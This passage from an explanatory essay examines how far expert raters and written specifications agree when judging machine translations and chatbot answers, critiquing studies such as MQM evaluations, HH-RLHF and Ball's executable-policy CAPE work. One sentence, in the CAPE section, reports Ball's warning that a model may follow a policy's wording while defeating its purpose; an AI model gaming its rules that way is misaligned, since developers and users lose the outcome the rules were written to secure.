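Agreement also depends on the items being compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines expert preferences among six systems that answer research questions. Several of the systems were similar in quality, and agreement was substantially higher when the researchers kept only three, one good, one middling and one poor. Agreement also varies with the particular experts, since the programming figures of 48% and 75% come from different pairs of the same three people.

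### What carries over from translators to other experts

Some features of translation should make agreement easier. Both experts can check a translation against the source text, so they can both confirm an error such as a wrong date. The error categories have had years of development, and many of the annotators apply them regularly. The source also largely determines the length and format of a good translation, whereas differences in length and format are among the most common reasons people disagree about which chatbot answer is better.

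Other features of translation make agreement harder. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and the outputs of good systems often differ only in small errors. A physician comparing a safe dose with a dangerous one has an easier choice. Translators' agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to agreement in another field, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

Evidence from outside translation supports the more general finding that expertise and time don't remove disagreement about close comparisons. Professionals who spent over an hour on each GDPval comparison still disagreed often, as did translators who spent 14 minutes on a segment. The finding applies less well to narrow questions with checkable answers, such as those in MKA, where agreement was nearly perfect.

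The causes of disagreement among translators are harder to generalize beyond translation. Translators missed many errors because they had to find scattered slips in mostly good text, while a HealthBench physician answered one question about one answer and had less to overlook. Missing context is a bigger problem for physicians judging answers to health questions than for translators who can see the whole document. Correcting for how strict each rater is would change the psychiatrists' scores considerably but would have almost no effect on the HealthBench labels.

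A developer in a new field therefore needs to measure agreement there, including how consistently each expert judges the same case when shown it again. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so even that large dataset cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians' inconsistency.

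## Whether expert raters settle what counts as a good answer

A developer who cannot write down what makes an answer good may hope to get the standard from experts' choices. The best argument for this is that experts notice faults other people miss and have learned from practice how much each fault matters. If so, a reward model trained on enough of their preferences could learn the standard even if nobody can put it into words. Written rules always leave something out, and a good translator can often tell that a sentence is wrong before naming the rule it breaks.

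The idea combines two published positions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". For HH-RLHF, the chatbot dataset from earlier sections, they hired crowdworkers, chosen largely for how well they wrote, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Freitag and colleagues at Google hired experts and gave them a detailed standard, an explicit list of translation errors, which they call a "platinum standard" for other kinds of human evaluation.

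Experts are a good choice of rater because people who know a subject should be harder to fool. Bai's crowdworkers often chose answers with broken web links, and the team had not expected them to check many facts.

### Professionals and crowd workers on the same translations

The best evidence in favor of expert raters comes from Freitag's comparison of how different groups of raters judged translations from WMT 2020. Human translations were mixed in with the machine ones, without labels. One of the three human translations into German was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as possible. The table shows where each group ranked the human translations.

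| Raters | English to German, 3 human of 10 | Chinese to English, 2 human of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals marking errors | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals scoring from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Crowd workers scoring from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Original WMT ratings | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 (one not rated) |

The original WMT ratings are a poor test of expertise. The English-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, while the Chinese-English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese source. The fairest comparison is between the professionals and crowd workers who used the same 0–6 scale.

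For English to German, the crowd workers and professionals disagreed mainly about the paraphrase, which the crowd ranked below two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, while professionals can see that a freer one is correct. For Chinese to English, the crowd's average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and only one crowd worker rated each segment, compared with three professionals. The crowd may have had trouble telling the translations apart, rather than a different view of quality.

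Placing human translations first is a sign of good judgement only if they were better. That is plausible for 2020, when the machine translations into German had about three times the error score of the human ones. But the raters and the human translators belonged to the same profession and may have had the same tastes. Human translations also won't always be best. When Popov's professionals rated WMT24 translations into Russian, they ranked the human translation third.

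### Knowing the facts and choosing the trade-offs

The German human translations in Freitag's data had the lowest error scores for both accuracy and fluency, so they would come first whether a reader cared more about correct meaning or natural style. The professionals did not have to choose between the two.

Some of the machine systems did present such a choice. OPPO had error scores of 1.63 for accuracy and 0.62 for fluency, while eTranslation had 1.78 and 0.56. OPPO has the lower total, but eTranslation would be better if fluency points counted more than two and a half times as much as accuracy points. A translator can know German well enough to find every error and still not know which weighting to use. Freitag and colleagues warn that the unstated weights raters apply may not suit the purpose of the translation.

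Experts can follow different standards in different roles. Under the Google guidelines, adding information absent from the source is an error. The human translations into German lost almost three times as many points for such additions as the machine translations, and those from Chinese lost more than four times as many. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators may add words to make a text read better or easier to understand. If so, one group of professionals followed the guidelines and marked as errors words that another group had added to help readers.

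Chatbot developers face similar choices. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The raters judged one quality at a time, so the balance between the two depended on how the team mixed the data. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. OpenAI's team prioritised helpfulness during training. In both projects, the developers rather than the raters decided how to balance the two qualities.

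### A clear rule in the Egyptian Arabic data

A written rule can produce agreement where expertise alone does not. Alpha exceeded 0.90 for WMT25's Egyptian Arabic translations because a rule required raters to give zero to any text in the wrong variety, and about 60% of the translations were. Almaghout and colleagues therefore attribute the high agreement to this systematic problem with the translations rather than to the quality of the annotation.

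A small example shows how one rule can have such a large effect. Suppose two annotators score ten translations. Six are in the wrong variety, and both give them zero. The first annotator gives the other four 80, 60, 90 and 70, and the second gives the same four 60, 80, 70 and 90.

| Translations | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.95 |
| The four in the right variety | −0.40 |

The annotators agree almost perfectly overall because the gap between zero and the other scores is so large. But they disagree by 20 points on every translation that the rule does not decide, so a developer choosing between those four would learn almost nothing from the high alpha. The real annotators may have agreed much better than this on the remaining 40% of texts, but we can't tell from an alpha for the whole set.

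The rule still needed experts to apply it, because someone had to recognise that a text was in Modern Standard Arabic, and the language models mostly failed to penalise such texts. But the people who wrote the instructions decided that these texts should score zero, for news and social media posts alike. The experts' knowledge of Arabic did not determine that score. Egyptian newspapers normally print Modern Standard Arabic, so an accurate news translation in that variety could serve many Egyptian readers well, although it would sound out of place in a casual social media post.

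### Translating to a specification

The designers of MQM expected annotators to know what a translation was for. They define a good translation as one that has the "required accuracy and fluency for the audience and purpose" and meets whatever else the client and translator have agreed (quoted in Kayano and Sugawara, 2025, *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*). Kayano and Sugawara connect this definition to skopos theory, a school of translation studies that judges a translation by how well it serves its purpose rather than how closely it matches the source. They argue that machine translation research has adopted MQM's error categories but often doesn't state the specifications a translation should meet.

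One study tested the value of stating a translation's purpose, using statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 listed Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It compared each company's official English version with four others. Google Translate produced the first, and ChatGPT produced the second from a minimal prompt. For the third, ChatGPT also received a specification of the purpose (such as appealing to global investors), audience and tone. For the fourth, ChatGPT used that specification to revise the Google translation.

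Two bilingual professionals read the specification and marked errors without knowing where the translations came from. Eighteen native English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, ranked the five versions by overall appeal. They had the specification but not the Japanese text.

| Translation | Error score, expert 1 | Error score, expert 2 | Readers' average ranking |
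|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Highest | Highest | 4th |
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 | 5th |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 | 3rd |
| ChatGPT with specification | 0.70 | 1.29 | 2nd |
| Google, revised by ChatGPT with specification | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1st |

Kayano and Sugawara conclude that specifications improve translations. The cleanest test compares ChatGPT's translations with and without a specification, and the experts disagreed about the result. The first found a third fewer errors with the specification, while the second found no improvement. Readers preferred the version with the specification, but the effect was small. The revised Google translation did best, but no version was revised without a specification, so there is no way to tell how much the specification contributed.

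The study reports a correlation of 0.985 between the two experts' error scores. Its p-value of 0.0021 is what five pairs of numbers would give, so the correlation seems to compare the experts' average scores for the five kinds of translation. It shows that they ranked the five kinds almost identically, but it is little evidence that they marked the same errors. Each expert sometimes marked an expression in one translation and left the same expression unmarked in another, so the specification did not prevent lapses of attention. Only 2 of the 24 people recruited for the task finished it.

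The specification also set the scoring weights. A style error counted 1.5 points and an accuracy error only 0.7, with no distinction between major and minor errors. A translation with two stiff phrases would therefore be penalised 3 points, while one with a mistranslation that misleads the reader would be penalised only 0.7.

| Scoring | A: two stiff phrases | B: one misleading mistranslation | Better translation |
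|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MQM weights | 2 | 5 | A |
| Weights for the investor texts | 3.0 | 0.7 | B |

Two experts could agree on every mark and still give opposite preferences if they used different weights. The investor weights are defensible for corporate slogans, in which Kayano and Sugawara found no serious accuracy errors, but would be dangerous for the accounts later in the same reports.

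One of the texts, from All Nippon Airways, centers on *waku waku*, a Japanese expression for excited anticipation. Google Translate and ChatGPT translated it as "excitement". The official version kept the Japanese words and added a sentence explaining them, which the Google guidelines might well treat as an addition error. Whether the explanation is a fault depends on whether the company wants to sound Japanese or to be brief. COMETKiwi, an automatic metric, gave the official translations the lowest average score of the five versions and Google Translate the highest. Kayano and Sugawara think such explanations may have lowered the official translations' score.

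### Finer categories and decision aids

If experts disagree because their instructions are vague, more detailed instructions should help. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) tested this at the translation company Unbabel. The company's general list of errors had no category for classifiers, the small words used between a number and a noun in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The team added this and other categories, wrote instructions for tricky cases, and drew decision trees for choosing an error's category and severity.

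Two annotators for each language then marked the same customer service chats three times, about a month apart, using a different list each time. The lists were Unbabel's old and new ones and a shorter one that Ye and Toral had designed for Chinese.

| Cohen's kappa, from English | Old list, 47 categories | Ye and Toral, 15 | New list, 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.628 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Korean | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.355 |
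| Simplified Chinese | 0.464 | 0.352 | 0.520 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.189 |

The new list raised agreement in only one language, and average agreement was almost the same with both lists, at 0.41 for the old and 0.40 for the new. (The article's text gives that language as Traditional Chinese, but its table shows Simplified.) The annotators already knew the old list, which may have raised their agreement when using it. In Korean, they also disagreed about whether to mark a large number of spacing errors. With the new list, one annotator marked 713 errors and the other 159, a difference that changing the categories cannot resolve.

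The new categories did help where both annotators had seen the same fault but had no specific category for it. In one Chinese sentence, a classifier was missing after the number 1. With the old list, one annotator called this an omitted determiner and the other chose a catch-all label for omitted words. With the new list, both chose "omitted classifier". But another new category, for words spelled out by sound instead of translated, caused new confusion.

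Klubička and colleagues had also adapted MQM, in their case for Slavic languages. Their annotators agreed more than Lommel's did, but the adaptation may not be the reason. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), from the same line of research, cautions that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Agreement through executable policies

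Ball (2025) makes the most ambitious case for written standards in *CAPE*, arguing that most requirements stop being subjective once the context is fixed. Ball works at Superficial Labs, which promotes training models on written policies. Where possible, Ball turns a requirement into an executable policy, a short program that checks an answer. For example, a hospital's policy might check that every drug the answer recommends is on the hospital's approved list.

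In Ball's main experiment, five annotators judged 500 model outputs in three ways.

| What annotators did | Kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Is this good medical advice?" | 0.42 | 63.2% |
| Checked that it recommends only approved drugs and flags reasons not to take them | 0.73 | 84.7% |
| Ran the policy and reported its verdict | 0.98 | 98.9% |

Agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.73 when the annotators were asked a narrower question. If a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack and the answer recommends an approved painkiller with all the right warnings, it passes the second check but is terrible medical advice. The rise therefore does not show that the annotators came to agree on what good medical advice is, or that context turns subjective properties into objective ones, as Ball concludes.

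The figure of 0.98 is even less informative about human judgement, because five people who run the same program on the same input should get the same verdict unless someone makes a slip. They will also agree if the program is wrong. A language model has to convert an answer into structured data before a policy can check it, and Ball puts the error rate of this step at 3.2% for the best models. If the model leaves out a drug that is not on the approved list, every annotator will report that the answer passed.

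When Ball's experts had to use judgement, detailed written criteria did not bring their agreement close to 0.98. Their kappas were 0.73 for whether an argument was sound, 0.71 for whether a proof was valid and 0.68 for whether code was correct. These figures are respectable, but most people would say that such questions have right answers. Ball rewrites the criteria when agreement is too low. This can remove real ambiguity, but it also favours criteria that are easy to agree on. For example, raters will agree more easily on whether an answer cites a source than on whether the source supports the answer.

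The published numbers are also inconsistent if annotators answered yes or no. Chance agreement would then be at least 50%, so 63.2% agreement between pairs of annotators would give a kappa of at most 0.26, not 0.42, and 84.7% would give at most 0.69. Perhaps the annotators had more than two options, or the percentages measure something else, such as how often all five agreed.

Ball's other main claim is that preference training has a structural limit. According to the paper, annotators disagree on 30% to 50% of subtle comparisons, even with expert raters and detailed guidelines, and neither more data nor better models can change this. The paper cites Bai and colleagues, who found 63% agreement on HH-RLHF. The remaining 37% is within Ball's range, but it is a single figure, from roughly 320 comparisons, for disagreement between two different groups of people. Bai and colleagues call the agreement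 poor compared with similar projects and suspect that the sample was unrepresentative.

Other evidence contradicts a fixed rate of disagreement. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time and a separate group agreed 77.3%, so both groups' disagreement rates were below Ball's range. Translators also agreed more when they had more time, and in Ball's own experiment, more specific questions reduced disagreement.

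As the derivation of the accuracy ceiling showed, a model can match raters more often than they match each other, so disagreement between raters does not cap a model's accuracy in the way Ball suggests. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. Ball is right on the narrower point that more data cannot settle a genuine difference in priorities.

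Ball's training results suggest that the labels matter more than the method. A model trained on human preferences with DPO, the method described in the section on accuracy, broke the written policies in 13.1% of cases. The rate fell to 5.8% when Ball still used a form of preference training but derived the preference pairs from the policies' verdicts. Correcting each faulty answer and training on the corrections lowered it to 2.5%. A developer who knows the requirement should write it down. But the test only measured obedience to those policies, so it could not detect anything the policies left out.

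A further experiment suggests that the corrections had left something out. After training on them alone, the model won 56.1% of preference comparisons. Adding preference training raised this to 63.7%, while violations rose only from 2.5% to 2.9%. Ball accepts that preferences are still needed for qualities such as humour and beauty, and warns that a model may follow the wording of a policy while defeating its purpose.

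Policies can also conflict, and Ball's system resolves these conflicts by fixed rules. Correctness comes before safety and organisational rules, which come before preferences about structure. Within a level, the policy with the higher priority number wins. If the numbers are equal, the system goes by the alphabetical order of the policies' names. Everyone who runs the system will therefore get the same result, but alphabetical order is not a good reason to prefer one answer to another.

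### Answers without a settled preference

Experts may also lack firm preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues separate stable preferences from weak or absent ones, and argue that developers worry about how to combine preferences before checking that raters' answers express any. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

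Some people give very different scores when they rate the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, one person gave 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same reply to "Hello". In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings from the same person differed by more than 30 points.

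Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person's two scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, made one up on the spot in 14, and had a real but unsettled view in only one. The rest were probably confusion about the task. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these proportions do not show how often people in the full dataset lacked a real preference. The cause assigned to each case is also partly a guess, since a slip of the mouse and the absence of an opinion can produce the same two scores.

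Removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the combined verdict towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could then amount to choosing the strict ones, so a developer who meant only to control quality would also be deciding how strict the standard should be.

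The study did not test professional translators, and the argument applies to some of their judgements more than others. The translator who repeated the Weibo task after two months gave nearly the same answers, so those judgements were fairly settled. Kocmi's annotators mostly marked different errors the second time, but they may have overlooked errors rather than lacked opinions. A translator who knows that *eingegeben* is wrong may still never have considered whether it deserves 1 point or 5. When forced to choose, their score may depend on the examples in the guidelines or on the sentence they marked just before.

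Consistent answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same ratings every time, and a developer might conclude that they have different values. If they were only answering different questions, the remedy is to reword the question rather than train a separate model for each rater.

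### What experts and specifications each supply

Experts supply facts about an answer, such as that *eingegeben* is the wrong verb, and informed guesses about how readers will respond to it. They also find gaps in the rules. For example, Silva's team wrote its guidelines after interviewing professional annotators about what they found difficult.

A specification states the purpose and the priorities. A restaurant that wants to use the burrata sentence in a German advertisement might specify that any mistake a reader would notice is major. A market researcher who only wants to know whether customers liked the food might specify that errors don't count if the writer's opinion is still clear. Two translators who agree about everything in the sentence would then score it 5 for the restaurant and 0 for the researcher. Without a specification, each translator has to imagine a purpose, and the preference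 data will mix those purposes.

Marking errors partly separates the experts' knowledge from judgments about how much style or accuracy matters. With a list of errors, a developer can reweight style and accuracy for a new purpose without hiring the translators again. A preference pair records only which answer the rater preferred under the weights they had in mind. Even in MQM the separation is incomplete, because calling an error major involves a guess about the reader.

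Neither experts nor a specification can show that the priorities are good. Kayano and Sugawara's specification asked for translations that would appeal to investors, which is what the companies wanted. A plain translation that shows how vague the original is might be more useful to someone deciding whether to buy shares. A researcher could check this by testing what investors understood after reading each version, but the study's readers only ranked the versions by appeal.
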